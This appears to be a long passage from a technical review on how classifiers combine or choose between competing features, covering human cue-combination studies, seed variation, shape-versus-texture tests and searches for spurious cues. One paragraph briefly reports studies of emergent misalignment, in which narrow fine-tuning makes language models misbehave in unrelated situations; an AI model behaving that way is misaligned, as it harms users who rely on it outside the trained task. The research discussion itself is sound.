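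In the study, adding the third cell moved nearly every pair 10 to 20 nats toward the intended feature. The classifier labeled the missing cell correctly in 69% of cases, but failed systematically when the original gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats. When the researchers instead added individual counterexamples from both conflict cells, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the training data.

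### Predicting conflicts from each cue alone

Researchers who study human perception have a more direct test of whether people combine cues. They measure how reliable each cue is on its own and use this to predict the result of a conflict. Ernst and Banks (2002) did this with sight and touch. Four people judged the height of a virtual ridge, about 55 mm tall, by seeing it on a display, feeling it between finger and thumb, or both. Noise in the display made the visible height less reliable.

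From the trials with one sense, Ernst and Banks estimated each sense's threshold *T*, a measure of how different two heights must be before a person can tell them apart. If people combine the senses in the way that minimizes error, the weight on vision should be:

weight on vision = *T*²(touch) / (*T*²(vision) + *T*²(touch))

The threshold for touch was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. The threshold for vision rose from 4% with no noise to 20% with the most noise, so the weight on vision should fall from about 82% to about 15%. The experimenters then presented ridges whose visible and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm and, for each one, found the ordinary ridge that seemed equally tall. The weights they calculated from these matches were close to the predictions.

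Using both senses also made people more precise than using either one alone, again by about the predicted amount. This helps to rule out the possibility that people relied on sight in some trials and touch in others. Switching between the senses could give the same average height, but the answers would be no more precise than those based on the better sense.

In older experiments, people held a square while looking at it through a lens that made it appear rectangular, and they perceived its shape almost entirely by sight. Psychologists call this visual capture. Ernst and Banks saw similar behavior when their display had no noise, and they explain it as ordinary weighting, in which a much more reliable cue can dominate without any special rule for discarding the other.

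However, the two heights in their conflicts never differed by more than 11%, and none of the four people noticed a discrepancy. Ernst and Banks suggest that people might discount one sense if the difference were larger. A typical conflict set has only large conflicts, since an input such as Spanish prose is entirely Spanish and entirely prose. Even if a classifier adds evidence when the cues disagree slightly, it may not do so on these inputs.

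Bankieris, Bejjanki and Aslin (2017), in *Sensory cue-combination in the context of newly learned categories*, extended the method to a task closer to classification. Fifteen people learned to sort two invented species by the pitch of their calls and the number of their droppings, which appeared as dots on a screen. Once they reached 90% accuracy, they sorted new examples with only a sound, only dots, or both, including some with slight conflicts. For categories, a cue's ideal weight is proportional to:

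distance between category averages / (sensory variance + variance within each category)

If the variances are equal, each cue's weight is proportional to the distance between the two species' averages on that cue, just as the linear classifier gives more weight to a longer shift. People relied on pitch more than their sensory precision alone would justify, because the species differed more in pitch than in dots. Their weights did not differ significantly from the ideal ones, although a sample of 15 may be too small to detect a modest difference. More importantly, people had a reason to use both cues because neither could separate the species perfectly, whereas a learner with an ambiguous training set can classify every example using either cue alone.

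Several groups have applied the same approach to vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) starts from an ideal observer, for which the text shifts the log-odds by the same amount with or without the image, and likewise for the image. It then allows for systematic departures from this ideal. The models' preferences shift as either source becomes more or less reliable.

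Other results fit the human pattern less well. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) had models estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line from an image and a written description. The researchers calculated ideal weights from each model's errors when it had only one cue, then compared them with the weights it used when the cues conflicted slightly. The average weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, against ideal values of 0.15 to 0.54. The two models that read the ruler worst also fell furthest below their ideal weights, even though those ideals already allowed for their poor reading. One possible reason is that the text gave an interval, and in 39% of conflicts the position in the image lay outside it. A model that treated the interval as a strict limit would have had reason to ignore the image.

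*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine models on estimates of length, location, distance and duration. GPT-5 Mini was perfectly accurate with text but used visual cues inefficiently. Good performance with one cue is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will combine it with another.

### Neutralizing one cue

The most direct test for mixing is to make one cue uninformative and see whether the other still determines the answer. If the classifier follows language when the cues conflict but also labels code correctly when language is neutral, it has learned something about both. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) ran this kind of test on simple networks in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*. They used small black-and-white images from three classes. The way pixels were scattered across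 the image predicted the class, and so did a combination of plus signs and crosses.

A network with 100 hidden neurons was 97% accurate on new images with both cues and 96% accurate with the scattered pixels alone. With the symbols alone it scored 33%, which is chance for three classes, so this network had in fact ignored the losing cue. It could have learned the symbols, since a network trained on them alone reached 100%, but that took an average of 849 passes through the training data, compared with 95 for the scattered pixels.

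The result changed when the scattered pixels pointed to the wrong class in 23% of the training images, which led the network to use both cues. It scored 85% on symbols alone and 77% on pixels alone. On new images with the same share of misleading pixels, it scored 87%, more than the 77% it could have scored by always following the pixels.

Removing a cue can cause its own problems because the altered input may be unlike anything in training. Wolnitza and Dellen trained another network on images that contained only scattered pixels. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 79% when symbols were added, although the symbols agreed with the correct class and the network had never learned to use them. A change in accuracy after adding or removing a cue may therefore reflect unfamiliar input. This explanation is unlikely for the network that ignored symbols, because that network scored 76% when both cues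 were present but 23% of the pixel patterns were misleading. That is about what it would score by following the pixels alone.

In the code example, the developer could neutralize language by writing half the comments in Spanish and half in English. French comments would be a poor choice because French may resemble Spanish more than English in the model's activations. A neutral passage should get X about as often as Y when text type is also neutral, and the developer can check this before using it. Burgert and colleagues prefer suppressing features to forcing a choice between them, partly because the same procedure can measure the effect of other cues, such as color, that a test of shape against texture leaves out.

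### Varying the strength of each cue

A graded test provides more information than removing a cue altogether. The developer could vary the share of Spanish in each passage and, separately, the share of code, with five levels of each for a total of 25 combinations. Let *a* run from −1 for entirely English to 1 for entirely Spanish, and let *b* run from −1 for prose to 1 for code. A regression then estimates the contribution of each:

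log-odds of X = *k* + α*a* + β*b* + γ*ab*

If α and β are both clearly above zero, both features affect the answers. The coefficient *k* measures a general lean toward X. The last term measures whether the effect of one feature depends on the other, so γ should be near zero if the evidence simply adds. With α = 5, β = 2 and the other coefficients at zero, the classifier favors X by 3 nats when the prose is fully Spanish. The two labels become equally likely when the share of Spanish falls to 70% (*a* = 0.4). The developer can locate that tie from the labels alone, without the model's probabilities.

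Random answers can distort such estimates. Bankieris and colleagues accounted for this with lapse rates, the shares of trials on which a person ignores the stimulus. If an analysis omits lapse rates, a classifier that guesses on one passage in ten could appear to give both cues less weight than it does.

Comparing α with β requires a common scale. Ernst and Banks could measure both cues in millimeters, and Bankieris and colleagues divided pitch and number into steps that were equally easy to tell apart. But a 10% change in the amount of Spanish has no obvious equivalent change in the amount of code. The two coefficients can show that both features matter, but their ratio depends partly on how the developer defines the scales.

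The regression can also make switching look like mixing. A classifier that follows language in long passages and text type in short ones would have positive α and β when the developer analyzes all the passages together. Individual passages near the tie point help separate the two cases. There, a classifier that adds evidence should have log-odds close to zero on most passages, while one that switches should answer confidently, choosing one label for some passages and the other label for the rest.

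## Following different features in different runs, checkpoints and inputs

Intermediate scores can also occur when models follow different features in different runs, at different points in training or on different passages.

### What a mean over seeds leaves out

Suppose the developer fine-tunes five copies of the code classifier, tests each on 200 conflict passages and gets a mean conflict score of 60% for language. Three copies may have scored 100% and two 0%, or all five may have scored about 60% because each follows language on some passages and text type on others. The mean is the same in both cases and would remain so with more passages, but the developer could tell them apart by looking at each copy's score.

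The two cases differ in how much scores vary between runs. Let *q* be the expected score and *n* the number of conflict passages. If a share *q* of runs always follow language and the rest never do:

variance between runs = *q*(1 − *q*)

If every run instead follows language on each passage with probability *q*, independently of the other passages:

variance between runs = *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*

With *q* = 60% and *n* = 200, the standard deviation is 49 percentage points in the split population and 3.5 in the uniform one.

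A result very close to the split case has occurred in practice. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to turn statements into questions. The training questions fit both the first-auxiliary rule and the main-clause rule. In one setup, five runs with different seeds followed the main-clause rule on an average of 60% of conflict sentences. Three of the runs scored 100%, so the other two must have averaged about 0%.

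Five runs are also too few to estimate how the population of runs splits. If half of all possible runs follow each feature, five runs will split three to two in 62.5% of experiments and four to one in 31%, and all five will agree in 6%. After a four-to-one split, the developer would report a mean of 20% or 80%, which looks like a clear preference.

### Runs that settle on a rule and runs that oscillate

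Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied two grammatical tasks, using 50 seeds for each training set. In the first, question formation, they call the first-auxiliary rule linear because it depends only on word order, and the main-clause rule hierarchical because it depends on sentence structure. In the second, tense inflection, the model puts a sentence like "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule matches the verb to its subject and gives "smiles", while the linear rule matches it to the nearest noun and gives "smile". In the training sentences, the nouns were either both singular or both plural, so both rules gave the same verb form.

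For question formation, the researchers kept the questions ambiguous and varied a second task, in which the model copied statements. Some statements had a center-embedded clause, which separates a subject from its verb, as "who doesn't sing" does in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Without such statements, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all the copied statements had center-embedded clauses, the runs strongly favored that rule. Copying a statement never involves choosing which auxiliary to move, so these examples affected which rule the runs learned without contradicting either rule.

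Every run scored perfectly on new sentences of the kind seen in training. Across five mixtures of copied statements, every stable run ended up following the hierarchical rule on either about 0% or about 100% of conflict sentences. When 10% of the statements favored the linear rule and the rest favored the hierarchical one, some stable runs ended near 0% and others near 100%. Unstable runs could finish anywhere in between.

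To measure instability, Qin and colleagues tested each run at checkpoints, copies of the model saved every 2,000 training steps. They then calculated the total variation, which is the average change in score from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/|*T*|) × Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Here Accₜ is the conflict score for the hierarchical rule at checkpoint *t*, and |*T*| is the number of checkpoints, about 150 in these runs. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of 0.6. One that climbs steadily from 0% to 100% has a total variation of only about 0.007, so a model can switch rules completely during training and still have a low total variation.

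On the original training data, all the runs reached 0% on the conflict sentences soon after their training loss (the error that training reduces) leveled off. The hierarchical rule began to appear only later, often with large swings. A developer who stopped training early would have reported that every run preferred the linear rule. Accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect throughout, so it would not have signaled the later change.

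Pruning experiments by Ahuja and colleagues suggest a reason for the swings. They took a checkpoint that scored 30% on conflict questions and switched off some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. One selection of heads scored 100% for the hierarchical rule and another scored 0%, while still answering familiar questions perfectly. Pruning could recover both rules during most of training. If the two compete within one network, a small change in their relative strength could alter many answers at once.

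The pruning method used some conflict sentences to choose the heads, so it selected for the rules it found. But the same method failed on untrained networks, and it found no linear rule in a network whose training data included 10,000 examples that contradicted that rule. The account may not apply to every network, because pruning found neither rule in models trained with one head per layer, even though those models averaged about 70% on conflict questions.

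### Stable runs that have no general rule

A run can also be stable without committing to either rule. Qin and colleagues varied the number of distinct sentence structures among the copied statements and counted the runs that scored above 95% or below 5% on the conflict set. They treated these runs as committed to a rule. When all the copied statements had center-embedded clauses, there were three regimes:

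| Distinct structures | Training | Behavior on conflict sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | Runs memorize structures and commit to no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable | Scores oscillate and differ between seeds |
| 50 or more | Stable | Runs reliably commit to the hierarchical rule |

When the statements mostly favored the linear rule, the researchers found the same three regimes, except that high diversity led to the linear rule.

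After copying statements with a single center-embedded structure, the memorizing models applied the hierarchical rule to questions with that structure or a similar one. On very different structures, they chose the right auxiliary about 25% of the time, which is chance. If a conflict set contained equal numbers of sentences on which such a model scores 100% and 25%, the model would score 62.5% overall. Every seed and late checkpoint might give that same score, so we could explain it only by breaking it down by sentence type.

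### Testing for a rule that switches between inputs

Qin and colleagues broke down their tense-inflection results by whether the misleading noun in the conflict sentences was in a prepositional phrase, as in "the keys to the cabinet", or in a center-embedded clause, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinet". When only 5% of the training sentences had center-embedded clauses, most runs scored below chance on the prepositional phrases, which means they leaned toward the linear rule. The same models scored around chance on the center-embedded sentences. With up to half of the training sentences center-embedded, most runs followed the hierarchical rule on both types. The results for the 5% mixture seem too weak to support the claim, in an appendix to the paper, that models always prefer the hierarchical rule on center-embedded sentences.

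The developer could look for a switching rule in the code classifier by dividing the conflict set by length and scoring each group separately. Each group needs both Spanish prose and English code, because otherwise a model that labels all long passages X and all short ones Y would appear to switch features. If each group has 100 passages and a score near 50%, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points from chance alone. A gap of 40 points would be strong evidence that the groups differ, at least if the developer decided to test length before seeing the results.

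That gap would still not show that length causes the switch, because the long passages might also be more technical. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish stratified tests, which compare groups of inputs, from contrastive tests, which change one property of an input and check whether the output changes. The developer could run a contrastive test by lengthening a short passage of Spanish prose with more Spanish prose on the same topic and in the same style. If the label reliably changes once the passage reaches a certain length, length probably controls the switch. A gradual change in log-odds would be better explained by a shift in how the classifier weighs its features than by a switch between two rules.

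Dividing the conflict set won't help if the model treats all conflict inputs differently from familiar ones. This happened in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which tested 270 small transformers on strings of parentheses. In training, "true" strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and were properly nested, while false strings had neither property. The conflict strings had equal numbers but improper nesting. Most models applied either the counting rule or the nesting rule to them, but a small cluster judged them by their first symbol. Those models must have used a different rule on familiar strings, because every model was at least 99% accurate there, and judging by the first symbol would have mislabeled half of the false strings.

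Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Only one-layer models trained without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, followed the rule. Some other one-layer models passed through a phase with the same conflict accuracy before they settled on counting. This case weakens the agreement-set check, because a model can use one of the intended features on every agreement input and neither on conflict inputs.

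### Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning and larger samples of seeds

Runs also diverge when the training data wasn't designed to be ambiguous. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. They changed only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. They then tested the copies on sentence pairs with the same words but different meanings, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that relies on shared words will wrongly judge that the first sentence implies the second.

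| Type of misleading pair | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |

The mean over all five types was 28%, but that figure isn't typical of either the runs or the sentences. Almost every copy failed on passives, while performance on prepositional phrases depended heavily on the seed.

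These accuracies alone don't reveal whether the copies fall into separate groups. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for groups in the weights of the same models. They blended pairs of models by averaging their weights in different proportions:

blended weights = α × weights of model 1 + (1 − α) × weights of model 2

If two models have reached the same region of good solutions, blends of their weights should perform about as well as the originals. Juneja and colleagues found two clusters of models. Blends within a cluster worked well, but blends across clusters had higher error on ordinary test data. Models in one cluster mostly treated sentences as unordered sets of words, while those in the other used shortcuts based on grammatical structure.

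In a related experiment on recognizing paraphrases, models near the boundary between clusters sometimes crossed it as training continued, but those near the center of a cluster became less likely to leave, so longer training would not bring all the runs into one cluster. Within each cluster, models nearer the boundary behaved a little more like those on the other side.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested for separate groups directly in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, training 80 seeds of each model on question formation. When 90% of the copied statements favored the hierarchical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% on the conflict set. Six-layer models split, with most at 100% and some at 0%. The researchers think the smaller models lacked the capacity to learn either rule properly. An intermediate average can therefore be close to nearly every run's score for a small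 model but hardly any run's score for a larger one trained on the same data.

Zhao and colleagues checked the split with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores is from the closest single-peaked distribution. The two peaks were statistically significant. They remained when the researchers measured the model's loss instead of counting right and wrong answers, so the scoring rule did not create them.

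Zhao and colleagues' results differ somewhat from those of Qin and colleagues, who saw two clear groups only after excluding unstable runs. Zhao and colleagues trained for twice as many steps, which may have given more runs time to settle.

They also found two groups among copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model, after resetting part of its last layers with 80 different seeds and training it further. With one mixture of data, some copies answered multiple-choice questions in the required format and others almost never did. The copies differed in what they had learned to do rather than in which of two features they preferred, but the result suggests that such splits can also occur beyond tiny models trained on artificial sentences.

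### Whether a preference belongs to a model or a procedure

If retraining changes the answer, a classifier may prefer language even though its training set doesn't always produce classifiers that do. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish the individual trained model, which they call an artifact, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the network's design, the training data and the way the starting weights are chosen. D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary held-out data. Training on an ambiguous set is an extreme example of an underspecified procedure.

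A developer who plans to release one classifier should test that copy. If it classifies by language on 95% of a well-designed conflict set, that result holds for the copy even if half of all other seeds would have produced classifiers that follow text type. But a retrained version needs a new test, even if only the seed changes. In the feature-strength study, too, which of two competing features the model followed sometimes changed when the researchers retrained on the same data.

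A training procedure is best described by a distribution over runs, such as "70% of runs follow language and 30% follow text type". Estimating that distribution takes more runs than researchers often use. If all five runs follow language, the share of possible runs that follow text type could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. With 50 unanimous runs, the limit falls to about 6%. Finding no hierarchical rule in any of 50 runs trained without center-embedded statements is therefore much more informative than a unanimous result from five runs.

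The 100 BERT copies shared the same pretraining, so their common failure on passives could be a peculiarity of one pretrained model. To allow for this, Sellam and colleagues released 25 versions of BERT pretrained with different seeds. They also proposed estimating the uncertainty of an average by repeatedly resampling both the seeds and the test inputs and recalculating the average each time. This gives a sound error range for the mean conflict score, but if the runs split into high and low scorers, there may be no run that scores near the mean.

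A procedure also has to specify when training stops. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Models mastered the narrow task before the wider misbehavior appeared. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misbehavior while keeping over 90% of task performance. Two developers with the same data and seed could therefore reach different conclusions if one trained for longer.

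Other results suggest limits to this kind of variation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that changing the learning schedule for one narrow task produced no strong examples of runs that fit the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pretraining runs, found that accuracy on standard benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two runs whose training loss had spiked. But those benchmarks don't set two features against each other, and the BERT copies also looked almost identical until McCoy and colleagues tested them on misleading sentences.

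Larger models may vary less between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word predictions of language models that differed only in their seed. The larger models' predictions diverged at first but became more alike again late in training, while the smaller models' predictions never did. Larger models may still disagree on conflict inputs, since the six-layer models that Zhao and colleagues trained disagreed more sharply than the three-layer ones.

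## Following a third feature or none

A conflict test compares two features, but the training data may contain many others that predict the labels equally well. In the code example, the Spanish passages also have accented letters, and the code has more brackets than the prose. Suppose there are *n* two-valued features that all agree in training. They can combine in 2ⁿ ways, but the training set contains only two of these combinations, one in which every feature predicts X and one in which every feature predicts Y. A rule can give either label to each of the remaining combinations, so:

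number of rules that fit = 2^(2ⁿ − 2)

That makes 4 rules for two features, 64 for three and 16,384 for four.

A classifier that sorts by a third feature can get any conflict score, not just one near 50%. Its score for language is the share of conflict inputs on which the third feature and language predict the same label. Sorting by passage length can give 50%, but a classifier that looked only for accented letters would score close to 100%, because nearly all Spanish prose contains them and English code almost never does. The developer would discover the mistake only when the classifier was given Spanish typed without accents.

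### Runs that collapse to one label

Some classifiers use no feature at all. In the feature-strength study, about 40% of fine-tuning runs on evenly matched pairs collapsed, producing classifiers that confidently gave nearly every input the same label and were no more accurate than chance. The cause is unclear, since either feature alone would have been enough to label the whole training set. Selection may partly explain this, because a pair whose runs collapsed for another reason would also have average log-odds of zero and look evenly matched.

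A classifier that uses both features can also give the whole conflict set one label if it is biased toward that label. Unlike a collapsed classifier, it can still label the agreement set correctly.

Collapsed runs pull the average toward 50%. If six of ten copies score 80% for language and the other four collapse and score 50%, the mean is 68%. Averaging the six working copies and reporting the four failures separately would be more informative. The developer can also rename the labels and retrain, in case the model tends to produce the letter X. In the feature-strength study, the winning feature was largely the same whether the labels were X and Y, M and N, or yes and no.

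A model may use neither feature because it gives every input the same label, or because it has memorized its training examples without learning a general rule.

### Cues that carry more than their names

Experimenters can introduce other features by the way they make test inputs. The feature-strength study checked for this by trying to predict the winner of each contest from unrelated properties of the text. Topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner no better than chance. A predictor that used only which words appeared was right about 67% of the time, which the study attributes to features such as language and code having distinctive vocabularies. That is plausible, but it also means the check cannot distinguish a preference for Spanish from a preference for particular Spanish words.

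Burgert and colleagues argue that other features leaked in with the texture in Geirhos and colleagues' test of shape against texture. When the repainting software gives a boat the "texture" of a chair, it also transfers the chair's colors and pieces of its contours, and spreads them over both the boat and the background. Kim and colleagues also found shape information in the texture cues.

In the comparison with people, participants answered by clicking icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have nudged them toward shape when they were unsure. The icons could therefore explain part of the gap between people and networks.

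### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict images with 800 ordinary photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and weakened one cue at a time. They disrupted global shape, an object's overall outline, by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, the contours of an object's parts. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed color by converting the photographs to grayscale.

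Twenty people took the same test. Each person saw only one version of any given photograph, for a fifth of a second, and then chose from a list of written category names. The table shows the share of normal accuracy that people and four of the networks kept.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | Over 99% |
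| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

People and networks both lost the most accuracy when local shape was disrupted, but the standard ResNet-50 lost far more than people did. With modern training, ResNet-50 kept more than twice as much accuracy, so the architecture alone does not explain the weakness. CLIP's results were closest to people's overall.

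These results suggest that local shape was a third feature in the older experiment, which considered only an object's outline and its texture. The repainting software replaces much of the original local shape with contours from the texture image, so some answers counted as texture may have been responses to those contours.

The pattern held across most categories. When Burgert and colleagues tested all 1,000 ImageNet categories, networks relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of them. When they suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape remaining, worse with only texture, and very poorly with only color.

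The 28% figure depends somewhat on the scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. When Burgert and colleagues instead accepted the network's top category whatever its probability, ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy without local shape and 84% without texture, so the order of the cues stayed the same.

### Why suppression and conflict can disagree

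Suppressing a cue measures how much a network relies on it, because the test shows how well the network does with the evidence that remains. A network can therefore prefer texture when cues conflict but barely need it in an ordinary photograph.

Suppose a photograph of a cat provides 2 nats of evidence from the outline, 2 from the texture and 4 from local shape, and the network needs 5 nats to choose "cat" over every other category. Removing only the outline or only the texture leaves 6 of the 8 nats, so the network still answers correctly, but removing local shape leaves 4, and it fails.

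If the cat is repainted with elephant skin, the outline still provides 2 nats for "cat". The skin provides 2 nats for "elephant" from texture and, say, 1 more from the contours that came with it. "Elephant" now has 3 nats to 2 for "cat", so the test records a preference for texture. Neither total reaches 5, so the network's top answer may be neither "cat" nor "elephant", as Kim and colleagues found for most of these images.

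### Whether suppression is a fair comparison

No filter removes exactly one feature. Burgert and colleagues measured the side effects of theirs, using local contrast and fine detail to estimate how much texture remained and the similarity of edges to estimate how much shape remained:

| Treatment | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
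| Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid | 100% | 18% |

Shuffling removed 82% of the shape by this measure, while the bilateral filter removed only 48% of the texture. A network that relied equally on both could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling. The filter was at least strong enough to reveal reliance on texture where it existed, because it caused large losses in networks trained on aerial and satellite images. (Networks trained on medical images often depended more on color.)

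Jiang and colleagues object that measures like these do not show how much a treatment hides an object's category. Moving a photograph five pixels sideways sharply lowers its shape scores, although the object is just as recognizable. Their own estimate of lost category information compares the distance between categories with the spread within each one:

separability = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

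loss of separability = 1 − (separability after treatment / separability before)

Their finding that convolutional networks rely more on texture comes from comparing treatments with similar losses.

However, their treatment for texture, Gaussian blur, has its own weakness because it leaves less shape intact than the bilateral filter does. Blurring would also impair a network that relied on fine contours, and matching the total loss of category information does not show which cue the network missed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not isolate shape and texture perfectly.

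A network might also fail on shuffled images because it has never seen the visible seams that shuffling leaves between tiles. Burgert and colleagues tested this by drawing the seams onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with seams alone and 7% with shuffling, so the seams could account for about half of the loss. They had much less effect on ConvNeXtV2, which kept 91% with seams alone and 35% with shuffling. Because the seams also interrupt contours, some of the loss they cause may reflect reliance on local shape.

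The standard ResNet-50 needs local shape, since it did much worse with shuffled tiles than with seams alone. It is still unclear whether it needs local shape more than texture.

### Randomizing a feature

Suppression weakens a cue, whereas randomization keeps it at full strength but makes it uninformative. The experimenter replaces a feature's value in each input with the value from another input chosen at random, and leaves everything else unchanged. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) randomized one feature while holding the rest fixed, then did the reverse. If accuracy falls to 50% in the first case and does not change in the second, the network uses only that feature.

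Shah and colleagues used artificial data with one simple feature, where a single threshold separated the two classes, and many complex ones, which needed several thresholds. Each feature predicted every label. Randomizing the simple feature reduced the networks' scores to 0.5, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Randomizing all the complex features, even 249 of them, left the scores at 1.0. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy once the simple one was removed.

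The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten digit in one half and a car or truck in the other. Four image classifiers used only the digit. In another experiment, networks relied entirely on a simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy and ignored complex ones that could have given 100%.

Randomizing everything else is the more powerful half of the test because it can rule out every other feature at once. Shah and colleagues could do it because they had built their inputs from separate parts. No one can randomize every other property of a Spanish essay while keeping its language and text type fixed. The nearest equivalent for the code classifier would be to collect Spanish prose and English code from many unrelated sources, which would vary many other properties but not all.

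### Searching for unknown features

A developer who cannot randomize everything else can instead test candidate features one at a time, but redundant features make this difficult. Suppose eight independent cues each agree with the label 95% of the time. In an additive classifier, each cue contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 nats, to the log-odds, for a total of about 24. Reversing one cue reduces the total to about 18, which leaves the label unchanged. A test that counts changed labels would therefore miss the cue, but one that measures log-odds would detect a drop of about 6 nats.

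*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) found the same problem in a real network. The network learned to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial cues, including a colored border and a patch in one corner. Counting changed labels revealed none of the cues in three of five seeds, but measuring changes in log-odds revealed all eight.

Candidate features can come from the model's mistakes. Alavi's method collects images that the model misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and compares them with training images that the model classifies correctly with high confidence. A vision-language model writes captions for both groups, and another language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "the background matters". An editing program then adds or removes the suspected feature, and the method measures how much the log-odds change.

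Any large edit may move the log-odds, so the method also needs placebo edits, such as replacing one water background with another. The test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos when Alavi used only minor pixel changes for comparison. With placebo edits as the standard, it confirmed none, although Alavi added this control after seeing the problem.

In bird photographs with two planted cues, the method identified both cues, the background and a watermark. With one seed, it found the watermark only after retraining the model to ignore the background, so one strong feature can hide another. The method worked less well on a language task, where it confirmed only features of writing style.

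The developer of the code classifier could start with its mistakes on the agreement set. Conflict passages have no correct label, but the developer can also look at those on which the classifier is unsure or departs from its usual pattern. If these are mostly Spanish passages with few accents, the developer could remove the accents from other Spanish passages and measure the change in log-odds. Altering the same number of unaccented letters would be a suitable placebo.

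*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes another approach, which uses sparse autoencoders to separate a network's activations into components that people can often interpret. The method ranks these components by their effect on the classifier's accuracy. A person then inspects the highest-ranked ones and removes any that seem irrelevant to the task. The developer does not have to guess the features in advance, but may still miss a component that nobody can interpret or that the autoencoder fails to separate.

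### Why no list of candidates is complete

Training a model to ignore a third feature can change which of the remaining features matters. On Alavi's bird photographs, training the model to ignore the background lowered its accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. A helpful background had previously outweighed the watermark in some of those images. Training the model to ignore the watermark likewise made misleading backgrounds more harmful. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that tests usually confirm only that a model avoids known shortcuts, and that removing these can lead it to exploit others.

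Testing more candidate features improves the search but cannot complete it. Suppose a classifier sorts by language unless a passage contains the word "marmalade", in which case it answers Y. If no test passage contains that word, the classifier will look the same as one that always sorts by language. The developer could add "marmalade" to the list of candidates, but the same problem would arise with some other word or combination of words. Alavi derives a statistical guarantee for a model's error rate, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of edit on the list.

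The developer can still put an upper bound on how often unknown exceptions occur. If the classifier gives the label predicted by language on all 200 passages in a random sample, the developer can be 95% confident that exceptions occur in less than about 1.5% of such passages. That bound applies only to passages from the same source. On a website of breakfast recipes, for example, "marmalade" might appear in one passage in ten.

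## Failing to represent a feature well enough to use it

A classifier may sort by language because it cannot tell code from prose. Text type may be absent from the model's activations, or so hard to extract that the classifier would need thousands of examples to learn it. Text type may also be easy to extract but have no effect on the answer. Any of these could produce a conflict score of 100% for language, but the remedies differ. A model that lacks the feature may need different pretraining, whereas one that doesn't use an accessible feature may need only a few examples in which sorting by language gives the wrong label.

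*Representation in large language models* (2025) draws a similar distinction between activations that carry information and a system that can use it. Most failures to represent a feature are a matter of degree, but a feature can be completely absent if the input loses it. For example, if software converts every passage to lower case before the model receives it, no amount of training will teach the model to detect capital letters.

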